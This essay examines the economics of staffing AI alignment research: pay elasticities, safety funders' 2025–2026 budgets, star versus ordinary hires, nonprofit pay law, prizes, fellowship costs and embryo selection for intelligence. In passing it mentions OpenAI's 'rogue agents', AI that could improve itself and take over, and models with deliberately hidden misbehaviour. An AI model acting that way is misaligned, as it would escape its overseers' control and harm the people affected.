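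Newer estimates seem to disagree about how strongly researchers respond to pay. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) studied American patents from 1970 to 2019. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by only 0.14%. The response has weakened from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% since.

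In *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, Lehr (2025) found a much stronger response at individual companies. He estimates that an average company that cut inventors' pay by 10% would lose about 23% of them, while a company with a large research staff would lose about 13%. Smaller companies have no power over pay, since their inventors would go elsewhere.

Both results can be right, because people change employers more easily than fields. A company can attract inventors from its rivals by paying more, but if all the companies pay more, they mostly bid for the same inventors. The formula for how payroll growth divides between people and pay gives very different results for a doubled payroll, depending on which estimate is used.

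| Source of the estimate | Who doubles the payroll | Supply elasticity | Researchers | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, 1996–2019 | A whole field | 0.07 | +5% | +91% |
| Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, 1970–2019 | A whole field | 0.14 | +9% | +84% |
| Lehr, companies with large research staffs | One company | 1.3 | +49% | +35% |
| Lehr, average company | One company | 2.3 | +62% | +24% |

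The figures for a whole field probably understate how strongly researchers respond to pay. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured the value of patents to the companies that own them, and an employee typically receives only part of that value. If inventors' pay rises by 0.2% when patent values rise by 1%, an elasticity of 0.14 with respect to patent values is equivalent to 0.7 with respect to pay. Doubling the payroll would then bring in 33% more researchers.

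METR and Redwood Research are more like the smaller companies in Lehr's study, although Lehr studied publicly traded companies and nonprofits could be different. In his model, inventors also have personal preferences among employers, so a growing company has to hire people who are less and less keen to work there. A nonprofit that relies on people accepting lower pay because of its mission could face this problem early, since its first twenty employees are likely to be the ones who wanted the job most.

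For alignment as a whole, the elasticity probably lies between the two sets of estimates, since engineers can switch from other AI work fairly quickly but new theorists may need years of study. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues recommend making it easier to change fields, for example through affordable online courses and interdisciplinary research. For alignment, that would mean spending money to help people move from machine learning or mathematics, perhaps before raising salaries.

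They also find that high wages today can attract more people into research later. Some students who read about Deitke's $250 million in 2025 presumably chose machine learning because of it. Alignment organisations may eventually be able to hire a few of them, though people who chose the field for the money are unlikely to accept much lower pay to work on alignment.

### Low pay as a test of commitment

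People who run and fund mission-driven nonprofits disagree about how much to pay, and have often argued about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site many people in AI safety use. Some think low pay selects for commitment, because people who mainly want money don't apply. Others think it keeps out good people, including committed ones with children or debts, and then leads organisations to complain of a talent shortage.

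Both effects are real, and which one matters more depends on how well an organisation can judge its applicants. In an invented example, 100 people are qualified for a job at a nonprofit, and 30 of them are committed to its mission. At $150,000, only 20 of the committed people apply. The other 10 and the 70 who aren't committed need $400,000. If the nonprofit offers $400,000, all 100 apply, and it has to interview them to find the 30 who are committed.

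If interviewers judge commitment correctly 80% of the time, 24 committed people pass and so do 14 of the others, so more than a third of those who pass are not committed. If interviewers are right 95% of the time, about 28 committed people pass and only 3 or 4 of the others. Low pay is most useful as a test of commitment when the employer has no better one, and a record of several years of published work on alignment is a better one.

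A candidate who accepts low pay may be committed, but may also be rich already, have no better offer, or expect the job to lead to a better-paid one. Sauermann and Roach found that the most able candidates ask for more money in either kind of job, so a low salary probably screens out some able candidates as well as people who mainly want money.

Evidence from start-ups, however, suggests that an employer can pay less and still hire better people if enough of them apply. Some PhDs accept less pay to work at a start-up, but Roach and Sauermann found that start-up employees came, on average, from higher-ranked PhD programmes than employees of established companies, according to the business school ESMT Berlin. Start-ups could choose the most talented applicants because so many people wanted the jobs.

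Hiring managers' comments to MATS Research suggest that, in alignment, that condition holds for junior researchers but probably not for senior ones. A nonprofit can reasonably pay a junior researcher less than a company would and still choose among excellent applicants, but it may have no candidates for a research lead if it offers the same discount.

Employers have reached different conclusions about pay. METR's raises and Redwood's high salaries suggest that both think they would lose people they want if they paid less, while FAR.AI plans to grow on much lower salaries. These pay decisions don't show whose hires are better or more committed. Comparing the people who accepted and refused METR's offers before and after the raises would be far more informative, and METR presumably has the records to do it.

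Nonprofits can also compete on working conditions, but companies increasingly offer good conditions too. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) analysed about ten million American job adverts from 2018 to 2025. Adverts that asked for AI skills were more likely than comparable ones to mention remote work and parental leave. Before generative AI spread in late 2022, small and medium-sized companies more often offered benefits in place of higher wages, whereas the largest tended to offer both. Since then, this combination has spread to companies of all sizes. A nonprofit that wants people to accept less money therefore needs to offer something companies can't easily copy, such as the freedom to publish results that reflect badly on those companies.

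## What safety funders can afford

Step 4 of the argument is that safety funders can't match what the companies pay. The funders' combined budgets roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. The largest funder could now afford any one of the offers that reporters have attributed to Meta, but not thirty of them, and most of its money already has other uses.

### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest safety funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025 to all its causes, which include global health and farm animals. Its grants for technical AI safety, the category closest to alignment research, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its published AI grants for 2025 total about $400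 million, including technical safety, AI policy, training programmes and related work.

The figure for 2026 is less certain. In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by May it expected to give around $1 billion to AI work from Good Ventures alone. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that it was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes. About half of that is for global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That leaves about $1 billion for all other causes, including AI, animals and pandemics. AI will therefore get less than $1 billion unless the total exceeds $2 billion or some of the GiveWell money goes out later.

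Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. The usual estimate for 2026, $350 million, comes from doubling what Longview directed in the first half of the year.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is new to funding AI safety. Its first wave of grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations (*Update on the People-First AI Fund*), and it gave nothing to AI safety that year. In March 2026 the foundation's chair promised at least $1 billion over the next year across all programmes, which cover diseases, jobs, communities and "AI resilience" (Taylor 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). A few months later, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). Resilience covers pandemics, cybersecurity and young people as well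 as the safety of AI models, so an even split among the four would give model safety about $33 million. The $250 million in the table extrapolates from the whole resilience programme, so it probably overstates what alignment researchers will get.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
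| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Smaller funders together | About $30M | About $50M |
| Total | About $555M | About $1,780M |

The total includes some money twice, because some of these funders give to each other's programmes. It also covers much more than alignment research. At Coefficient Giving, technical safety made up about two fifths of published AI grants in 2025. If the share is similar across all the funders in 2026, about $700 million will go to technical work. Governments and companies add smaller amounts. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund for independent research, reached more than £27 million after a contribution from OpenAI, according to Business Today (2026).

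### One star or 300 researchers

Matching the $300 million over four years that Wired reported as the top of Meta's offers to OpenAI staff would cost a funder $75 million a year, or 7.5% of a $1 billion budget. If Coefficient Giving's AI grants come to only $500 million, the share is 15%. In 2025, $75 million would have paid for more than 95 of Coefficient Giving's average technical safety grants. It is about twice the $36.6 million grant that Redwood Research received that November.

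The same $75 million would pay 300 researchers $250,000 each. The star therefore has to contribute as much as 300 of them for the trade to be worthwhile, if salaries are the only cost. But every researcher also needs computing power, support staff and somewhere to work. If these cost *c* per person, a star with pay *W* has to be worth

(*W* + *c*) / (*w* + *c*)

ordinary researchers with pay *w*. Setting *c* at $250,000 halves the number of researchers that the money can buy, so the star has to replace about 150 people.

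| Star's yearly pay | Share of a $1 billion budget | Researchers the star must match, salaries only | With $250,000 of other costs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 0.1% | 4 | 2.5 |
| $10M | 1% | 40 | 20.5 |
| $75M | 7.5% | 300 | 150.5 |

Hiring a top researcher for $1 million is often worthwhile. A research lead who makes ten junior people 50% more productive adds the equivalent of five researchers, and hiring managers told MATS Research that they lacked such leads. To be worth $10 million, a researcher has to change what a large part of the field does.

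Studies of star scientists give a rough idea of how much one researcher could add to the work of others. When a star in the life sciences died, collaborators' output fell by 5–8%. If an alignment researcher had an effect of that size on each of 500 people in the field, it would be like adding 25 to 40 researchers, worth $6 million to $10 million a year at $250,000 each. That assumption is generous, since most stars influence far fewer people. The star's own research would add to that value, but it would have to be extraordinary to justify $75 million.

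The comparison is less unfavorable to the star for two reasons. First, each researcher added to a field may contribute less than the last. If output grows with the square root of headcount, going from 500 people to 800 raises it by 26%, not 60%, so the star only has to raise output by more than 26%. Second, 300 good researchers may not be available at $250,000 each, both because so much hiring would push up pay and because nobody could supervise them. But a funder that can't find them this year can save the money, so the star still has to be compared with what the $75 million could buy later.

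A funder could pay for one such hire, or even three. Matching Meta for 30 people would cost $2.25 billion a year, more than all the safety funders combined expect to give in 2026. So step 4 is true if alignment needs most of the people who got nine-figure offers, but not if it needs only one or two of them. At $10 million a year each, 30 people would cost $300 million, which funders could manage with difficulty. At $1 million each, they would cost $30 million, less than Redwood's grant.

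### Donors who own AI shares

Rising company values make researchers more expensive, but they also make some donors much richer. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, described what Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 when it filed to go public. Its seven founders held about 1.69 billion shares, and each had pledged to give away 80% of their stake. At the last private price the pledges were worth about $79 billion. Three weeks later Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which made them worth

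1.69 billion × 0.8 × $83 ≈ $112 billion.

If the founders gave away 5% of that each year and a fifth of the donations went to AI safety, the field would gain $1.1 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving's expected AI budget.

Anthropic's employees are another source of funding. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of them take part in the company's donation programme. The company matches shares pledged by longer-serving employees three to one, and those pledged by newer employees one to one. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the match would add about $53 billion. Other shareholders pay for the match, which Weinberg described in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* as a surprising item in the figures shown to prospective investors.

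Anthropic also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Neither the fund nor the foundation exists mainly to support alignment. Anthropic has talked about using its fund to help workers affected by AI, and the OpenAI Foundation's largest commitments include curing diseases.

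Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that wealth from the two companies could add about $37 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming donors give away a tenth of $370 billion annually. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field's budget would double.

Higher AI share prices don't necessarily make star researchers easier to afford, because they also raise what many of them would lose by leaving. Suppose a group of funders gets $1 billion a year from donors without AI shares and another $1 billion from donors who own them. The funders want to hire people who each have $10 million a year in unvested AI company shares, and they have to replace all of it.

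| AI company values | Funders' yearly budget | Cost of one such person | People they could hire | Researchers at $250,000 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | $1.5 billion | $5M | 300 | 6,000 |
| Today's | $2 billion | $10M | 200 | 8,000 |
| Double today's | $3 billion | $20M | 150 | 12,000 |

When AI shares double in value, safety funders can afford more ordinary researchers but fewer stars who hold a lot of shares. Each of those stars then costs as much as 80 ordinary researchers, up from 40, so a boom in AI shares is a reason to hire people who don't own any.

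### Promises, lock-ups and independence

The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. In its filing, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients. The estimated total of the benefit fund, employees' pledges and the match also fell from $156 billion to $144 billion when the share price dropped from about $95 to $87.64 within a few days.

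Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away nearly everything, though he expects AI's dangers to make this generation feel more urgency (ABC News, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). The philosopher Leif Wenar is a harsh critic of effective altruism, the movement from which much safety funding grew, but he trusts Anthropic's employees to keep most of their promises.

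Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. After that, many donors will probably give through donor-advised funds, which provide an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. A nonprofit that relies on these pledges to hire someone for $10 million a year in January 2027 could run out of cash long before the first gift arrives.

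The end of the lock-up may also make employees like Lena in the earlier example easier to hire, because they can then sell their vested shares. Funders could wait until spring before offering them very high pay.

Independence is a harder problem, especially for researchers who check the companies' claims. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has usually been stricter than that, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses.)

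Donors may also unintentionally favour work that suits their company. Transformer suggested that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, would probably get little of Anthropic's wealth, while groups that evaluate models in ways that make the company look responsible would get a lot. Passing the money through Coefficient Giving puts some distance between donor and recipient, but one of Coefficient's founders, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and its money still comes mostly from Facebook shares. For a star auditor, money from Facebook shares is worth more than the same amount from Anthropic, but there is much less of it.

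This dependence is also dangerous because, as TNW pointed out, a crash in AI shares would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny, perhaps just when companies in financial trouble most need watching. In the table above, funders who hired 8,000 researchers at today's values would have to lay off 2,000 of them if values halved. A four-year contract with a star would make the cuts worse, because the funders couldn't easily cancel it.

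### Too few grantmakers and employers

Funders also need people to evaluate grants, and by one count only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. To give away $1.8 billion a year, each of them would have to place $30 million to $60 million. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that when it can't fill such a post, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

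Some people dispute this explanation because several well-known safety organisations could each use another $10 million, and a specialist shouldn't need long to approve a larger grant to a group whose work Coefficient already knows. Coefficient's staff reply that some of these groups want other donors, that some of the extra work wouldn't be valuable enough, and that other groups are in a queue for review. The queue reflects a shortage of grantmakers, but hiring more of them would help with the shortage of valuable work only if they created better uses for the money.

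Expensive hires take little of a grantmaker's time. One decision to hire a star can commit $75 million, while Coefficient made nearly a hundred decisions to give the same amount to technical safety projects in 2025. But a bad hire wastes about a hundred times as much money as a bad project grant. A grantmaker who funds 95 projects will learn which ones were good and can adjust, but one who funds a single star can't learn much until several years of pay are gone.

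Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, is also having trouble hiring for itself. Some of the people it wants could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company and think they would do about as much good there. Coefficient says it won't match the companies' total pay, but it may raise its own and expects to help other safety organisations do the same. It is therefore relying on people to accept lower pay for the sake of the work.

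Few nonprofits could make good use of a star researcher paid $75 million a year. The salary would exceed most of their budgets, and someone who has run a frontier company's largest training runs would need an enormous computing budget to do anything similar. A funder could instead build a new laboratory around the star, but the salary would then be only part of the cost. Coefficient has found that creating organisations initially takes far more of its staff's time per dollar than funding existing ones, though the new organisations can later absorb more money.

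### US law on nonprofit pay

American law requires charity salaries to be reasonable for the work but doesn't cap them. If a charity overpays someone with substantial influence over it, such as its chief executive, that person must repay the excess and owes a tax of 25% of it. If they don't repay it in time, they owe a further 200%. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can also owe a tax.

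A charity can protect itself by having board members without a personal interest approve the pay in advance, compare it with pay for similar jobs and write down their reasons. The tax authority then has to show that the pay was unreasonable. The comparison can include jobs at companies, so Meta's offers make a very high salary easier to defend. But a board might struggle to show that a theorist with six colleagues has a similar job to the leader of Meta's model training.

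A separate rule makes such salaries expensive even when they are reasonable. Charities owe a 21% tax on an employee's pay above $1 million. The tax used to apply mainly to a charity's five best-paid employees, but Congress extended it to all employees for tax years beginning in 2026 or later. On a salary of $75 million it comes to

0.21 × ($75 million − $1 million) = $15.5 million,

which would pay another 62 researchers $250,000 each. On $10 million it is $1.9 million, and on $1 million it is nothing.

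The public might object more strongly than the tax authority. A $75 million salary would probably appear in the charity's public tax filing, next to its tax-deductible donations. Safety funders have reason to worry about this because Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 because of his fraud, had been one of the field's largest donors, and the press wrote as much about his penthouse and private jets as about his grants. Berger says that effective altruism still "has a lot of baggage". One scandal about lavish pay could lose safety organisations donations and political influence worth more than the star's salary.

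### Offers to the world's best mathematicians

Greg Colbourn's *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (2023) makes the most detailed case for paying far more. It proposes an invitation-only fellowship for people such as Terence Tao and other mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. Fellows would get perhaps $5 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to work on alignment for a year, whatever the results. A panel of leading alignment researchers could choose them by naming their "dream team".

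Many great mathematicians care little about money for themselves, but Colbourn argues that they could use it to fund scholarships or found an institute, and that few have ever turned down a large sum for work that isn't immoral. Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists, but they all stayed close to their earlier research. That fits the studies of inventors, in which people changed employers for money much more readily than they changed fields.

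Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, accepted an offer from OpenAI to work on alignment after readers of his blog asked what it would take for him to do so. As far as outsiders can tell, he needed a serious offer and an interesting problem, but not $5 million. Asking other people the same question would cost a funder almost nothing.

Colbourn thinks somebody should test Yudkowsky's objection to such offers. How good would the funders' judgement have to be? Suppose each fellow has a probability *p* of being worth *K* ordinary researchers and is otherwise worth one. At $5 million a year the fellow has to be worth 20 researchers at $250,000, so the offer pays off on average if

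*pK* + (1 − *p*) > 20.

More than 19% of the fellows have to succeed if a success is worth 100 researchers, but 2% is enough if it is worth 1,000. At $75 million a year, the left side has to exceed 300, which is impossible when *K* is 100 and requires a 30% success rate when *K* is 1,000. Someone who believes that alignment depends on rare insights can therefore defend $5 million offers even if they are a poor judge of people. To defend Meta's prices, they also have to be good at spotting who will have those insights.

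Colbourn proposed starting with a two-week retreat, where guests would spend a week reading and a week talking to alignment researchers. He would offer the longer fellowship only to those who became seriously interested. Even if a funder paid 20 guests at the $5 million rate, the two weeks would cost less than $4 million. People at the main safety funders knew of the idea, but none of the funders ran a pilot. Colbourn suspects they feared the downside. He shelved the proposal himself after FTX collapsed, because it seemed the wrong time to talk about such sums. By the time he published it in 2023, he had come to think that a worldwide halt to developing the most powerful AI was more urgent.

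Some of the fear is justified. Very able people who come for the money may find that making AI more capable pays better, which Colbourn concedes could defeat the whole plan. Others might write clever papers on the wrong problem that everyone else would feel obliged to read because of their authors' reputations.

These objections are much weaker against a retreat than against a year's salary, and the retreat is cheap enough that safety funders were probably wrong not to try one. If it had failed, they would have spent about a tenth of the Redwood grant and learned something about how readily exceptional people change fields.

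### Large prizes

Funders who offer prizes don't need to identify the right people in advance. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million in 1996 to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to space twice within two weeks. By 2004, 26 teams had spent more than $100 million between them, ten times the prize. A prize that nobody wins can also cost the funder little. Google's prize for a private Moon landing expired without a winner, though the teams had invested hundreds of millions of dollars.

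That arrangement moves the risk to the researchers, and the best-paid give up the most. Ines, in the earlier example, could earn $20 million a year at a company, and Tom, a mathematician, could earn $600,000. If each has a 5% chance of winning after a year's unpaid work and cares only about the money, the prize would have to be at least $400 million to attract Ines and $12 million to attract Tom. A prize of $50 million would attract many people like Tom and hardly anyone like Ines. Tom would also need something to live on during the year, so a funder should offer modest grants as well as the prize.

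A $100 million prize for solving alignment would be hard to judge. There is no agreed test for whether a method would keep a system more capable than people under control, whereas anybody could check whether a spacecraft had reached space twice. The prize would need judges who could recognise a solution, and the field is short of such people. A team that fooled the judges would be paid for a dangerous mistake. Funders can instead offer prizes of $50,000 to $500,000 for narrower results, such as a proof of a stated theorem or a method that exposes deliberately hidden misbehaviour in a test model. These prizes would be easy to judge and to afford.

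## What creating new talent would cost

Training another alignment researcher costs far less than hiring a famous one. Ryan Kidd of MATS Research put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when the organisation was raising money for its 2026 programmes. That is about a twelfth of METR's top salary. Fellows spend twelve weeks on a research project under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic or Redwood Research.

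That figure may now be too low for technical work. For its winter 2027 fellowship, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month in computing power, for a total of up to about $62,000 over twelve weeks. It also pays for housing, meals and travel. More than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one, and a year's extension adds $92,000 in stipends. The website Granted, which covers research funding, estimates that Anthropic's fellowship costs more than $75,000 per fellow over four months, most of it for computing power.

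A funder cares about researchers the field would not otherwise have had. If a fellowship costs *C*, a share *r* of fellows stay in the field, and a share *a* of those would not have entered it without the fellowship, each additional researcher costs

*C* / (*r* × *a*).

MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, so *r* is about 0.75. *a* is much less certain. MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 programme, and people strong enough to be admitted could often have entered the field without it. A survey asked alumni what difference the programme had made to them, but only 123 answered, and MATS warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni. If *a* is 0.25, an additional researcher costs $218,000 at Kidd's price, or $800,000 if computing power and an extension raise the cost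 of a fellowship to $150,000.

Most of these researchers are junior, but hiring managers told MATS Research that they were short of senior people. If one in ten eventually becomes a research lead and the other nine contribute nothing, producing a lead costs between $2.2 million and $8 million. That is still far less than the $75 million a year at the top of Meta's reported offers to OpenAI staff. One in ten is plausible, since Kidd says that 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have founded safety organisations or teams.

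MATS can't grow as fast as this price suggests, because it needs about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows. Doubling it would take another 100, and most people who could mentor are the senior researchers everyone is already trying to hire. Training is the kind of supply subsidy Romer recommended, but how fast it can expand depends on how much time senior researchers can spare. If alignment needs people more able than anyone alive, training can't produce them either.

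### Choosing among embryos

Companies already sell a weak form of human intelligence enhancement. In IVF, a clinic fertilises eggs in a laboratory, often producing several embryos for a couple. A company can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which the parents can use to choose which embryo to implant. Some companies, such as Orchid, calculate only health risks, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station, but at least two, Nucleus and Herasight, offer tests for intelligence.

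Small (2026) reported in *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ* that these services cost up to $50,000. A single IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Live Science (2026), so parents who wouldn't otherwise need IVF may pay much more.

Estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection vary. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the highest-scoring embryo would have an IQ about 2.5 points above the average embryo's. Herasight claims 6 points with five embryos, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November 2026 that Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos.

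A standard formula explains most of the disagreement. The expected gain over the average embryo is

gain = *k* × 15 × √(*R*² / 2),

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves *R*² because siblings differ less from each other genetically than strangers do. The factor *k* is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

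If the score predicts 5% of the variation, the gain is 2.8 points with five embryos and 3.7 with ten. The five-embryo figure is close to the estimate by Karavani and colleagues. To get 6 points from five embryos, the score has to predict about 24%. If the Nucleus figure of 14.3 points is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, the best is only about 7 points above average, so the gain is probably not much larger than these.

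Choosing from more embryos doesn't help much. Even with a genetic predictor that explains 24% of the variance in IQ, choosing the best of a hundred embryos adds 13 points, while the people Benson-Tilsen hopes for are seven standard deviations, or 105 points, above the mean.

A small increase in average IQ proportionally increases the number of people with exceptional IQs by much more. Among 10,000 children with an average IQ of 100, a normal distribution predicts 0.3 with an IQ above 160. If every child gains 6 points, it predicts 1.6. At $50,000 per child, the whole group costs $500 million, or almost $400 million for each additional person above 160. The same spending works out to about $15 million for each additional person above 145.

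Even 6 points may be too optimistic. The review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned that polygenic screening isn't ready for use in clinics. *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021) discusses theoretical work that predicts few benefits from selecting embryos by polygenic score. Companies can check their scores on adult siblings, but nobody has yet followed a large group of children selected for intelligence as they grew up.

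### Stronger methods

Benson-Tilsen wants methods that add 30 to 50 IQ points and thinks the most promising ones are in reprogenetics, biotechnology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. A laboratory that had learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells could select repeatedly, growing new reproductive cells from each round's best without anyone being born in between. Five rounds that added 6 points each would add 30, though later rounds would gain less because earlier ones use up some of the useful variation. Other routes are to choose the best individual chromosomes from each parent or to edit many genetic variants over several rounds.

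If such a method added 30 points, about 230 of the 10,000 children would have an IQ above 160. If it added 50 points, about 2,500 would.

In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's list of ways enhancement could backfire, one guess is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong reprogenetics technically possible within 5 to 10 years. Much less money is available so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2 million to $4 million in its 2026 grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with Benson-Tilsen as one of the people recommending grants. That is at most 2% of the low estimate and about 0.2% of what safety funders together expected to give that year. The round covers more than reprogenetics.

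Enhancing living adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably drop reprogenetics if somebody started an effort to enhance adults on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods such as brain implants and gene editing in the brain to take decades. Researchers can look for useful genetic variants in data from living people, but they have no comparable data on how to make an adult brain smarter. Each experiment might take years, and adult brains have lost much of the flexibility of children's brains.

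### Benefits beyond alignment research

Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, hopes that some enhanced people will solve alignment, but much of his case for enhancement would hold even if none of them tried. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can improve itself and probably take over, and he argues that people want it mainly for the cures and wealth it promises. If millions of human geniuses were already providing these, he thinks fewer people would want to gamble on AGI, though he concedes that this effect is probably not very large.

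He also thinks that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient takes a surgeon's knowledge. Similarly, someone can build a dangerous AI without understanding how to build a safe one. If he is right, added brainpower should help safety more than it helps recklessness.

Enhancement might also change what AI researchers believe. Smarter leaders of AI companies might see the danger sooner. Researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings against AGI as ignorance if the warnings came from many people who were obviously more able than today's researchers. If enhancement were widely available, most of society would become more able, including at policing the few who want to risk building AGI.

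These arguments are plausible, but they depend on enhancing a great many people. A hundred enhanced people might solve a hard research problem, but they couldn't make a whole society rich. Very able people also disagree about AI risk today, and some of those who take the danger seriously work at AI companies anyway.

Reprogenetics would also help parents avoid passing on disease. Benson-Tilsen expects parents' demand for this to fund much of the technology, because laboratories would use nearly the same methods to lower disease risk as to raise intelligence. A safety funder might then need to pay only for the parts that the fertility industry neglects.

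### What critics object to

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists arguments against enhancement, though Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't believe all of them. One of the best is that research that makes AI more capable may use extra brainpower better than alignment research does. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments in parallel, see quickly what works and combine their ideas. Progress in alignment often consists of understanding why a class of solutions fails, which everybody has to learn before going further. If so, adding many fairly smart people would speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Regulation might benefit least, because explaining the danger of AI to politicians takes time and effort more than brilliance.

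One reader objected that millions of living people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. Estimates in the discussion settled at roughly six or seven million. If the field has 1,000 technical researchers, all with IQs above 145, it has attracted about 0.015% of that group. Most of the group have probably never considered the work, but counting on 1% of enhanced children to choose alignment means assuming a rate about 65 times higher.

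Other critics worry about safety. Scientists estimate the effects of genetic variants from people who carry ordinary combinations of them, so the effects of hundreds of favourable variants together might not add up as predicted, and side effects could take decades to appear. Benson-Tilsen replies that high IQ tends to go with lower rates of most mental illnesses, with a slight link to autism as the main exception he knows of. That is reassuring about small changes, but it is little evidence about a child whose IQ is 50 points above what their parents would otherwise have expected. He thinks parents should stop at a few standard deviations per trait, because pushing any trait too far would bring health problems.

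The ethical objections apply whether or not the technology works. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* reports disability advocates' warning that screening sets a biological standard for a good life and devalues people who don't meet it. Fechtel's *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) criticises the companies for pressuring parents to help their children compete from the start of life. Live Science points out that most Americans can't afford the procedure, so it could widen inequality.

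In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen asked effective altruists to take up enhancement, and readers raised the history of eugenics. One argued that governments and voters will decide how people use the technology, whatever its inventors intend, and that groups who see others as genetically inferior have treated them terribly. Benson-Tilsen answers that eugenics imposed one idea of good traits on everybody, whereas he wants parents to choose freely and the technology to be cheap and legal for all. Those are good principles, but they don't answer the reader's objection that he won't be in charge. Funding this work could also hurt a safety funder's reputation, because many people it hopes to work with would not want to be associated with enhancement.

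Another reader mentioned the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that the reader credits with raising IQ for less than $1 per point. Embryo selection costs over $8,000 per point if it adds 6 points for $50,000. Benson-Tilsen supports removing lead but says that it can only be done once, and that humanity especially needs more very smart people. A small gain across a large population would also produce such people. If 50 million children with an average IQ of 100 each gained one point for $1, about 500 more of them would end up above 160, at $100,000 each. The real number would surely be lower, since lead may affect the most able children differently and the reader's price may be wrong, but embryo selection would be cheaper only if the number were thousands of times lower. However, removing lead can't replace the strong methods, because it won't produce anyone seven standard deviations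 above the mean.

### A billion-dollar example

Suppose a funder spends $1 billion on developing a strong method and then $50,000 on each of 10,000 children, for a total of $1.5 billion. All the numbers here are invented. The method has a 50% chance of working and a 30% chance of producing adults in time to matter, and 1% of the children become suitable alignment researchers. The expected number of researchers is

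10,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 15,

at $100 million each. This average hides a gamble, because the funder has a 15% chance of getting 100 researchers and an 85% chance of getting none who arrive in time.

| Change to the example | Total cost | Expected researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | 15 | $100M |
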